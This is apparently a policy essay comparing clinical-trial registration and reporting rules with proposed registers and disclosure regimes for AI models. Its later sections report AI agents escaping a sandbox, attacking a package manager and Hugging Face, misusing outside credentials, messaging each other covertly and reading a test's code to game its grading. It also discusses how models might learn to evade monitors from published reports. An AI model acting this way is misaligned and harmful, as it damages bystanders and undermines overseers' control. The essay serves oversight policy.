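In 1997 the US Congress ordered the creation of a trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, but sponsors often ignored it. Medical editors had more influence. In September 2004, shortly after the paroxetine settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would not publish a trial starting after 1 July 2005 unless the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between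 May and October 2005.

The editors could do this without a law because companies and academics both wanted to publish in leading journals. But the threat meant little to a sponsor that did not want to publish, as was the case with lorcainide.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many US trials to register them and report the results. They must register a trial within 21 days after the first participant joins, a slightly looser deadline than the editors' rule sets. They must normally post summary results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last measurement of the main outcome. Congress left many details to a later regulation, which took effect only in 2017.

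The EU adopted its own regulation on clinical trials in 2014 and began applying it in January 2022. A sponsor needs a country's authorisation, including a favourable ethics review, before starting a trial there. The public database covers phase 1 trials too, although sponsors can delay publishing some information about them. Sponsors must post results within a year of a trial's end and can face fines if they don't, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

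US law requires less disclosure. Sponsors do not have to register phase 1 drug trials, which are usually the first in which anyone takes a new drug. A sponsor can also post results as late as three years after a trial's primary completion date if it certifies that it is still developing the product and that the FDA has not yet licensed it. An abandoned drug like lorcainide would not qualify for this delay, but a drug still in development would, even though other people may be about to take it in new trials.

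The table shows who must receive what under US law as a new drug moves through testing.

| Stage | What the FDA receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Before the first test on people | The application, normally 30 days ahead | Nothing |
| Phase 1 | Safety reports in 7 or 15 days; a yearly report | Nothing |
| Start of phase 2 or 3 | The protocol, before the trial starts | A registry entry, within 21 days after the first participant joins |
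| One year after the primary completion date | Continuing safety and yearly reports | Summary results, unless the sponsor certifies a delay |
| Three years after the primary completion date | The same, if trials continue | Summary results, at the latest |

Many sponsors register trials that the law doesn't cover, often because journals expect it. Journal editors also exempted most phase 1 trials at first, but dropped that exemption for trials starting after 1 July 2008. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024 and that the US reporting law does not apply to most of them.

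### TGN1412 and the sharing of phase 1 results

A trial in London in March 2006 showed why early results matter to people outside the company. The German company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. Six healthy men received it, and two more received a placebo. Staff gave the doses about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before anyone could learn from the first man's reaction. Within 90 minutes they began to have a severe inflammatory reaction, and several organs later failed in all six, as Suntharalingam and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All six survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

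Nobody had bypassed the regulator. The British medicines agency had authorised the trial, and an ethics committee had approved it. The dose had also looked cautious, since monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the men received 0.1, a margin of

50 / 0.1 = 500

The monkeys were a poor guide because their T cells responded much less strongly to the antibody than human ones did.

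The government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine, to find out how to prevent another such accident. The group's report, published later in 2006, recommended that researchers treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. It also proposed basing the first dose on an estimate of the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, rather than mainly on the largest amount that animals tolerate.

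The Duff report also discussed how companies and regulators could share findings from unpublished early trials and animal studies. It mentioned an unpublished case from about ten years earlier, in which one person reacted badly to a related antibody treatment. That result might not have stopped the TGN1412 trial, since the treatments were not identical, but the people assessing the risk should have had it. The report recommended that regulators find ways to exchange safety information from phase 1 trials and look into an open database.

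The Duff report therefore identified a weakness in confidential oversight that faster reporting by one company would not fix. Each sponsor knows its own results, and each regulator knows what its own applicants have sent, but a danger common to a class of drugs may appear only when somebody combines the results.

### Did registration change what trials found?

The best-known evidence that registration makes researchers report trial results more honestly comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper examines 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Researchers published 30 of the trials before 2000 without registering them first. They published the other 25 in 2000 or later, after registering them.

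| Result on the main outcome | Before 2000, not registered first | 2000 or later, registered first |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005). Registration offers a plausible explanation because it stops researchers from measuring many things and presenting the best result as the one they were looking for. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of producing a "significant" result on any one measure, the chance of at least one such result among ten independent measures is

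1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real measures overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the temptation to choose whichever measure shows a benefit is clear. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers running those trials had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones.

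The study also makes some rival explanations less likely. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials did not generally compare drugs with stronger treatments. Industry involvement was common in the later trials and would, if anything, have biased results towards showing a benefit. Selective publication is also a poor explanation, since sponsors publish nearly all trials this large.

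Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't show that registration caused the decline. The registered trials are all newer than the unregistered ones, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the funding institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

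According to the study's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Researchers registered these trials before publishing the results, but many must have done so after the trial had begun. Registration could still have stopped them from changing the main outcome at the last minute. But the study is weaker evidence for registering trials before the first participant joins, which is what the editors' rule requires. Registration probably helped, but the study doesn't show how much of the fall from 57 to 8 per cent was due to it.

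### How many sponsors report their results

A trial register helps regulators oversee sponsors only if the sponsors fill it in. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) repeatedly downloaded the entire US register between March 2018 and September 2019 and used the legal criteria to identify trials that were required to report results. Of 4,209 such trials, 1,722 (40.9 per cent) had reported within the year allowed. Including late reports, 63.8 per cent had reported, and 1,523 trials had no results at all. Compliance had stopped improving by July 2018, six months after the first results were due under the new reporting rule.

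Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had, after adjustment for other differences. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This may be because companies usually have enough staff to report on time but sometimes have a reason not to, although the study couldn't examine motives. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent reporting on time.

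These figures leave out another 666 trials that had permission to delay, about one in seven of those otherwise due. DeVito and colleagues also had to exclude some trials because the register doesn't show whether a trial belongs to a confidential FDA application, which can determine whether the law applies. The secrecy of these applications therefore makes compliance with the law harder to check.

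Other studies have found similar gaps. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) checked whether trials followed the older European rule, which also allowed a year to report results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that researchers had registered only 64 per cent of trials at seven universities in advance. Prescrire gives recent figures for France. In 2026, the FDA published an analysis of trials that had passed their deadline and very likely fell under the 2007 Act.

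| Study | Trials | Share with results in a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Goldacre and colleagues | 7,274 in the EU, all due to report | 49.5% (68.1% for commercial sponsors, 11.0% for others) |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 in the US, all due to report | 40.9% on time; 63.8% including late reports |
| California universities | 1,091, completed 2014–2017 | 46% |
| Prescrire | French trials completed in 2021 | 69% in the private sector and 21% in the public sector, within three years |
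| FDA | US trials, analysed in 2026 | 70.4% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the California study includes trials that the reporting law may not have covered, and some missing results appeared in journals instead. Even so, researchers at those universities had made results public in any form for only 58 per cent of trials within two years, rising to 81 per cent within five.

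US reporting has probably improved since 2019, when 36 per cent of due trials had no results. The FDA's figure for 2026 is 29.6 per cent, while an independent tracker's, cited in TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, is 21.5 per cent. The gap means that the regulator and outside researchers disagree about which trials are required to report results. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames a badly written law that forces FDA staff to dig through each trial's files. King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not say what period its analysis covered. Outsiders therefore can't easily reconcile the two figures.

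### Warnings without fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for missing results, but as of November 2026 it had not fined anyone, according to TranspariMED. The agency first sends the sponsor a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance, and it can impose a fine if the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within another 30 days.

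The FDA rarely goes beyond the first step, a pre-notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. That could mean that most sponsors complied after the first warning, or that the FDA did not pursue those that ignored it. The list in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* includes response letters for six of the eight formal notices, dated between three and ten months after the notice. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more notices, sent in October to the companies Duchesnay and Addex.

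On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. It asked them to comply voluntarily. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often".

Mass reminders take little work because the FDA doesn't first have to establish that each trial falls under the law. TranspariMED, which had recommended them, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, citing the success of similar reminders in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind a petition for fines, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". The FDA had already turned down the request for fines but agreed to publish its pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

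The reminders will probably help most with academics who have forgotten an old trial or never knew they had to report its results. They are less likely to move a company that is deliberately hiding a bad result, since it already knows the requirement and has seen that the FDA does not impose fines. The FDA can stop a trial while it is running if the sponsor withholds safety reports, but the trial is usually over by the time summary results are due, so the agency has much less leverage.

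## Would a register like the one for clinical trials work for AI models?

A register like the one for clinical trials would make it harder for AI developers to hide unfavourable test results, but it would do less to prevent accidents such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Drug oversight relies on volunteers who consent to the risk and on staff who can recognise a bad reaction. The victims of the July intrusion had not consented, and OpenAI's staff missed the early signs. The power to stop a trial would work fairly well for AI, but the reliance on consent would not. The rules on when to register, what to register and how to judge the results would need to change.

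### When a developer would have to register

A US drug company applies to the FDA before it gives a new drug to a person, since that is when the drug can first hurt someone. For an AI model, the equivalent point could be the start of a training run above a computation threshold, the first run in which the model acts as an agent, the first internal deployment, or public release.

In *AI Model Registries*, the most detailed proposal for an AI register, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) tie registration to public release. They looked at drugs, pesticides and nuclear facilities and concluded that companies in all three industries have to register before their products can harm the public. They acknowledged that a model could cause harm before release, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing. But they thought that earlier registration would demand much more from governments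 and developers, including work on models that are never released. That was a reasonable compromise in 2024, but it would have left OpenAI's prototype off the register permanently.

Requiring registration at internal deployment would also have been too late to cover an incident on 8 May 2026, which happened during a training run. OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. According to OpenAI, the agent tried and failed to get to the internet by attacking the package manager.

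The closest equivalent to the first dose in a clinical trial is the first run in which a model can use tools that connect to anything outside its sandbox. A computation threshold is still useful for excluding students and small companies, but it makes a poor trigger by itself because a model that is only learning to predict text can't yet act on anything. McKernon and colleagues suggest a general threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and 10²³ for models that specialise in dangerous subjects such as cyberattack. With those thresholds and the tool-use trigger, a developer would normally have to register a frontier model before reinforcement learning with tools began.

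### What counts as one model

A drug usually stays the same throughout a trial, and a sponsor that wants to change the dose has to amend the protocol. But a model changes with every training step, and its developer may keep dozens of versions. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3.

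They would let developers register a family of models together. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable existing version by, say, 20 per cent in size, training computation, training data or the results of a capability test. Otherwise, the developer would just add its name. This saves paperwork, but a developer could grow a model in small steps. Four increases of 19 per cent would double its size without requiring a full entry:

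1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0

Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry.

A harder problem is that size and computation may not show what makes a version dangerous. OpenAI's prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so if the two had belonged to one family, the register might have required only the prototype's name. The important difference was the prototype's later training for persistence and working with other agents.

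Clinical trial registers avoid much of this difficulty because they list trials rather than drugs. One drug can have many entries, each with its own plan. An AI register could similarly list each training run or series of tests, and require an amendment when the developer gave the model new tools, opened a network connection or removed a safeguard. The FDA has already adapted its rules to medical software that keeps changing. *ClinGuard* (2026) explains that the maker of an AI-enabled device can file a plan listing the changes it is authorised to make later. An AI developer could register daily fine-tuning in the same way and report only departures from the plan, but it would still have to test for unplanned abilities.

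### People who never agreed to take part

Safety rules for drug trials focus on the participants, who consent to the risks. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* defines a serious reaction by its medical outcome, so the definition would not cover a company's loss of its passwords and source code.

In July, OpenAI's agents affected other bystanders besides Hugging Face. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base for further attacks. They also used exposed credentials belonging to account holders on other services. These people could not have consented in advance because nobody at OpenAI had planned to involve them. The consent requirement in the drug-trial model therefore fails here, and better consent forms would not fix it.

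A register could help limit exposure to AI tests. The sponsor of a drug trial sets the number of participants beforehand, but an AI test with a route to the internet has no such limit. The register could require the developer to name every outside system that its agents may contact and to get the owner's permission. Any contact with another system would then count as a serious event, even if it caused no damage.

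### Stopping a test

The FDA can halt a drug trial by telephone. An AI test is easier to halt in one respect, because a developer can switch off a model at once, whereas a drug stays in the body. But agents can do a lot of damage before anyone orders a halt. In July, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A developer needs to be able to stop its own tests within minutes, without waiting for a regulator.

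Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has done. On 19 July a second unannounced OpenAI model found material for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. An order to halt a test would therefore have to cover related models and any systems the agents had altered.

The regulator's power would be most useful when a developer wants to restart. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had seized control of the package manager. Under a hold like those placed on clinical trials, it would have needed permission first. An official might have been as confident in the repairs as OpenAI, but would not have faced the same pressure to get results. OpenAI has since promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

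### Reading the results

A drug regulator can compare deaths or recoveries in a treated group with those in a placebo group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recommends clinical research as a model of independent review, but warns that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints like these. AI models also change so quickly that an audit may soon be out of date.

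A test's result can depend heavily on the software around the model. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the intrusion. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and other software that ChatGPT uses. A regulator would need both rates to avoid mistaking the model for safe or misjudging the product. A useful register entry would therefore have to describe the prompts, tools and safeguards in each test. The clinical trial format needs to change to include these details, but better forms won't be enough until researchers agree on what to measure.

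### A mock entry for OpenAI's prototype

This entry is invented. It shows what OpenAI might have filed when it restarted the tests on 7 July, based on facts the company published later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI |
| Model | "Internal Model 1", a research prototype with no planned release |
| Scale | Comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol; exact training computation not public |
| Training aims | Persistence and work with other agents, among others |
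| Users | A small number of OpenAI staff |
| Test | ExploitGym: 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Main result to report | Share of tasks solved (assumed) |
| Safeguards | Refusals reduced; no production classifiers, system prompt or automatic review of actions |
| Monitoring | Security alerts on the research network; no monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
| Route to the internet | None intended; software arrives through a package manager that can itself go online |
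| Earlier problems | On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the package manager; known flaw patched |
| Who can stop the test | Not public |

The last few rows would have given a technically skilled official good reason to ask questions. Agents had just taken over the only service linking their sandboxes to the internet, and OpenAI was about to give them the same kind of task again with few safeguards. A less skilled official might have read "none intended" and "patched" and asked no questions.

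The entry would have helped more reliably after the break-in. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it did not know which model had attacked it, an authority with such a register could have called every developer that was running a hacking test. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, so a prompt call might have saved up to four days.

### When a drug-style safety report would have been due

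The table applies the 15-day deadline for serious drug reactions, and the 7-day deadline for life-threatening ones, to the two early warnings at OpenAI. It compares the resulting dates with 21 July, when the company told the public.

| Start of the period | What staff had seen | 7-day report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents leaving messages for each other and getting forbidden internet access | 2 June (49 days before 21 July) | 10 June (41 days before) |
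| 27 June | Agents probing the research network during ExploitGym | 4 July (17 days before) | 12 July (9 days before) |

A report based on the May warning would have reached the regulator at least a month before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. After the June warning, the 7-day deadline would have fallen a week before the break-in, but the 15-day deadline would have fallen during it. The 7-day deadline is for life-threatening events, and nobody's life was in danger, so an AI rule would need its own definition of an urgent event. An escape from a sandbox is an obvious candidate. Drug safety reports are confidential, so a similar rule for AI would have informed the regulator by these dates, but not the public.

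Neither period in this calculation would necessarily have started. The 15 days begin only when the sponsor decides that an event qualifies, and no one at OpenAI seems to have decided that in May. In June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. If OpenAI had first recognised a reportable event on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it actually told the public. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but a reporting duty like this depends on staff understanding what they have seen.

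One idea in the drug rules that would help is to judge whether an event is unexpected by checking it against a list written beforehand. An AI developer could list the behaviour it expects in a test. Messages between agents that were supposed to work separately would not be on the list, so any employee who saw them would know to report them.

Drug sponsors must also report an important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts to probe the systems around them, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Software that counted such events could have started the reporting period automatically, but it would have produced false alarms, particularly in hacking tests, where most attacks are permitted. Someone would still have to choose which events to count, but they could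 choose before the test, when there was less pressure to keep it going.

### Hidden scores on a public leaderboard

The closest parallel between drugs and AI is selective reporting. A sponsor can publish its successful trials and leave out the failures, and an AI developer can do the same with versions of a model. The best-documented AI case concerns Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B is

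P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that process images.

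Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality because every score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the website, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was statistical noise.

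It was noise, but that supports the researchers' main point, because a company that can choose among noisy scores will tend to choose a lucky one. The margins of error suggest that luck typically moved each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). If a company tested 27 identical copies, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high:

2 × 10 = 20 points

That would raise the model's apparent chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to about 53 per cent. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of its gain from choosing among them would have reflected real quality.

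LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but LMArena objected that they had chosen the amount of variation themselves. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though they disclosed that Cohere submits models to LMArena.

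The researchers wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The operators chose a milder remedy. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of these models, the site marks that model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

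New votes correct the released model's score but do not show how the others performed. If a company tests a model and abandons it, the public never sees its score, much as doctors didn't hear about the lorcainide deaths for 13 years. A missing popularity score does little harm, but withholding results would matter much more in safety testing, where a company could test ten versions for deception and publish only the most reassuring result.

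The ranking website could require companies to declare every version of a model before testing it, just as medical journals required sponsors to register trials. Companies that want a high ranking would probably comply. But the threat of exclusion would give a company no reason to declare a prototype like OpenAI's, which was never going to appear in a public ranking.

### Proposals for registers and licences

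The register McKernon and colleagues propose would apply once a model is publicly released and would require little of developers. An entry would cover the model's size, training data, computation, security and test results, and the developer would check it twice a year. The government would keep sensitive details confidential and could fine companies a percentage of their turnover. Businesses would also have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register. That check could be very effective against commercial developers, since an unregistered model would lose customers, but it wouldn't affect a model that only its developer uses.

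They advise against combining the register with licences for now, because safety tests and standards are too immature. Others would go further. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of a system in which a regulator approves frontier models, as the FDA approves drugs, but recommends that governments first build the necessary expertise and institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually refuse to authorise a model's release unless independent tests showed that it was acceptably safe. It would also allow tests during training, which makes it more relevant to unreleased models, but the regulator would still make its decision at release.

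According to SmarterX, the White House floated an FDA-style review of new models in May 2026 and partly backed away within 72 hours. President Trump's order the following month created a voluntary process instead. The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. This period comes just before release, whereas the FDA's 30-day wait comes before testing begins. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

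Critics of licensing worry about its economic effects and its potential for abuse. Lyons (2026) argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. It considered this especially dangerous because people use AI to express themselves.

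The warning about political abuse is a good reason to limit an official's power to refuse a model and to let companies appeal to a court. It is a weaker objection to a register that only records what exists. A more immediate problem for licensing is that the tests are immature. If an official can't tell which results indicate danger, a licence may give the public false confidence. A licence required only at release would also not have covered the July prototype.

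### Registering tests in advance

A narrower idea is to register the test instead of the model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that conferences and journals encourage or require researchers to file their plans before running experiments. Reviewers could then ask how many prompts and settings the researchers had tried before finding one that worked. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, similarly records whether a test's developers published a dated plan before building it.

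Researchers have shown that preregistration can work for models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their data, settings, rules for excluding results and criteria for choosing future models. They then ran the same test on the six eligible models that came out afterwards.

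Keeping the test fixed avoids the problem of a model that changes every day. But this approach worked partly because the new models were public, so anyone could see which ones the researchers had to include. With unannounced models, only the developer knows how many versions were eligible. A register of tests would also need to list those versions, or the developer could leave out the embarrassing ones.

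*Reproducibility* (2025) supports making advance registration compulsory in AI research, but cites evidence that it can lengthen projects and increase researchers' stress. It also notes that a mandate would need journals, conferences and reviewers to agree. A company that tests a model for its own purposes may not want to publish anything, in which case journals couldn't make it register.

Publishing a test plan carries another risk for AI that it does not for drugs, because the model may be able to read it. After reaching the internet in July, some of OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper and its public code to learn how the test graded answers. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they wrongly expected OpenAI's version of the test to reject the answers they already had. A register could publish a test's purpose and the main outcome it will measure, but keep the tasks and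 grading rules confidential until the test is over.

### Pathogens, chemicals and aircraft

Apollo Research considered drugs in *AI Behind Closed Doors* but gave more attention to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. It thought these were closer to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm could spread. The US rules for them also begin well before anything goes on sale:

- A laboratory needs a government certificate before it can even possess certain pathogens, such as Ebola virus. It must have plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and it undergoes a security risk assessment.
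- A company can research small quantities of a new chemical without the usual notice to the Environmental Protection Agency, but it must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may be exposed. To test-market the chemical, it must tell the agency the maximum number of people who could be exposed.
- A company normally needs a permit to test a new pesticide before selling it. The application covers harm to plants, animals and insects that the pesticide is not meant to affect.

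The pathogen rules fit unannounced models better than the drug rules do in two ways. They apply to any laboratory that possesses a listed pathogen, even if it doesn't plan to sell anything, and they protect people outside the laboratory who never agreed to take part. But officials can list Ebola because they already know it is dangerous. They can't judge a new model's dangers before anyone has tested it, so they would have to rely on a rough proxy such as training computation.

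The pesticide rules have a similar advantage because they account for harm to bystanders. The chemical rules are less helpful because their research exemption applies only to small quantities. A developer can copy a model onto more machines in minutes, and even a single copy can reach many outside systems if it gets online.

Aviation may offer the best model for incident reports. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites its compulsory reporting of safety occurrences and the exchange of those reports between organisations and authorities. Aviation reports also cover dangerous events that did not end in an accident, so AI reports could similarly cover an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox. Sharing such reports would have been particularly useful after the Irregular tests, which four developers disclosed separately over seven weeks.

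## What should regulators, affected parties and the public be told?

Regulators need early and detailed information about unannounced models, affected parties need fast warnings about their own systems, and the public needs regular summaries. The two most detailed proposals, Charnock et al. and Delaney et al., broadly support this split between regulators and the public but contain almost nothing about affected parties. The hardest question is how long companies and officials may keep a danger secret. This became urgent in December 2026, when the public learned that AI companies had told the US government months earlier about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

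### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions that a developer should answer about its internal models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions cover any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code. A model counts even if customers can use it too. Anthropic's Model 2 would clearly have counted, but OpenAI's July prototype might not have, because being tested isn't a privileged task and OpenAI hasn't said what its staff used the prototype for.

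On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they are much stronger, for example in hacking. It would report scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research. It would also report what share of the computing it uses to run models in-house goes to these internal models, averaged over the previous month.

That last figure is useful because a sudden rise suggests that AI is taking over research work. It is also the figure rivals would most like to see. If the share rose from 20 to 60 per cent in one quarter, a competitor could reasonably conclude that the company had a strong new model, and rush its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures, but an index that rises from 100 to 300 reveals the same jump. Their other suggestion, to give such numbers only to regulators or to outside reviewers who have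 signed confidentiality agreements, works better. They would handle some trade secrets similarly. For example, naming a model's family could reveal a new pretraining run long before release, so the developer could tell regulators first and the public after a short delay.

The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. This share matters most for a model that helps build its successor, because it shows how many of the model's mistakes a person has a chance to catch. A general answer about tasks, such as "coding and training data", reveals little, and companies already publish that much. A precise account of where models work in the pipeline could reveal a valuable method to a competitor. A developer may also be embarrassed to admit that nobody reviews most of the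 changes. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can't remove this problem, since the regulator may be alarmed too, but that is hardly a reason to keep the information from the regulator.

A developer's disclosures about safety mitigations would cover its monitoring and other controls, how it has tried to defeat them, and how its models score on tests for misalignment. This information could help an attacker. A company can describe its alignment training fairly freely, because this rarely reveals a specific weakness. Details of a classifier or a monitoring system are riskier, because they show attackers what to avoid. But keeping those details secret makes it harder for outsiders to find vulnerabilities that the developer missed. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities. The researcher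 needed inside access to do this, so the example supports sharing details with selected experts more than publishing them.

The governance questions cover:

- which uses the company prohibits
- the rules for staff, including how they can report problems
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it will respond
- how often it reviews these practices
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are

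The answers could expose poor procedures. A developer could also use them as an excuse, arguing that its own rules are good enough because a competitor's are weaker.

If a company won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safety mitigations apply, which behaviours the company monitors and how it will respond, and what share of pipeline changes an expert reviews. They chose these because the answers would be useful and take little effort to provide. The choice seems right for a regulator but less obviously right for the public, because two of the four questions concern safeguards, and the paper warns that details of safeguards could expose vulnerabilities.

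One proposal is for a regular report instead of a section in a system card, because a research prototype may never get one. The report would come every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a public summary and a fuller confidential version.

Charnock and colleagues do not estimate the cost but expect most of it to come from setting up the process. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A team of ten people costing $500,000 each would come to $5 million a year, or 1 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's law counts a developer as large. Staff time is scarcer than money because few people understand the newest model, and they are often the ones who should be making it safe.

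### Risk indicators and the confidential annex

Delaney and colleagues organise their reports around means, motive and opportunity. They ask for separate evidence about the model and about people inside the company who might misuse it. The table gives examples of their indicators.

| | The model | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research and programming tests; share of the company's real software tasks it can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | How much it helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
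| Motive | Results of honeypot tests; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour during ordinary use | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged as possible risks |
| Opportunity | The model's permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch | Number of people with each kind of access, including to versions without safeguards; logging; defences against manipulation and coercion |

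Most of the evidence about the model can go into a public summary, with redactions to protect intellectual property or public safety. The evidence about insiders goes to the regulator in a confidential annex, though a company can still admit a weakness publicly in general terms. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had yet achieved. This might have been new to legislators, but a competent spy would already have assumed it. A list of unmonitored accounts belongs in the annex because it would show a spy which accounts to use.

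AI models may also read public reports, and Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider this when deciding what to redact. A company that published exactly what its monitors look for could inadvertently teach its next model to evade them. Publishing how often the monitors catch planted examples of bad behaviour would be safer, and would give outsiders better evidence of whether the monitors work.

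Their reports would also have to include the strongest arguments against the developer's conclusion and explain why any evidence is missing. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the developer left out a test because it considered the test irrelevant or because the result was embarrassing.

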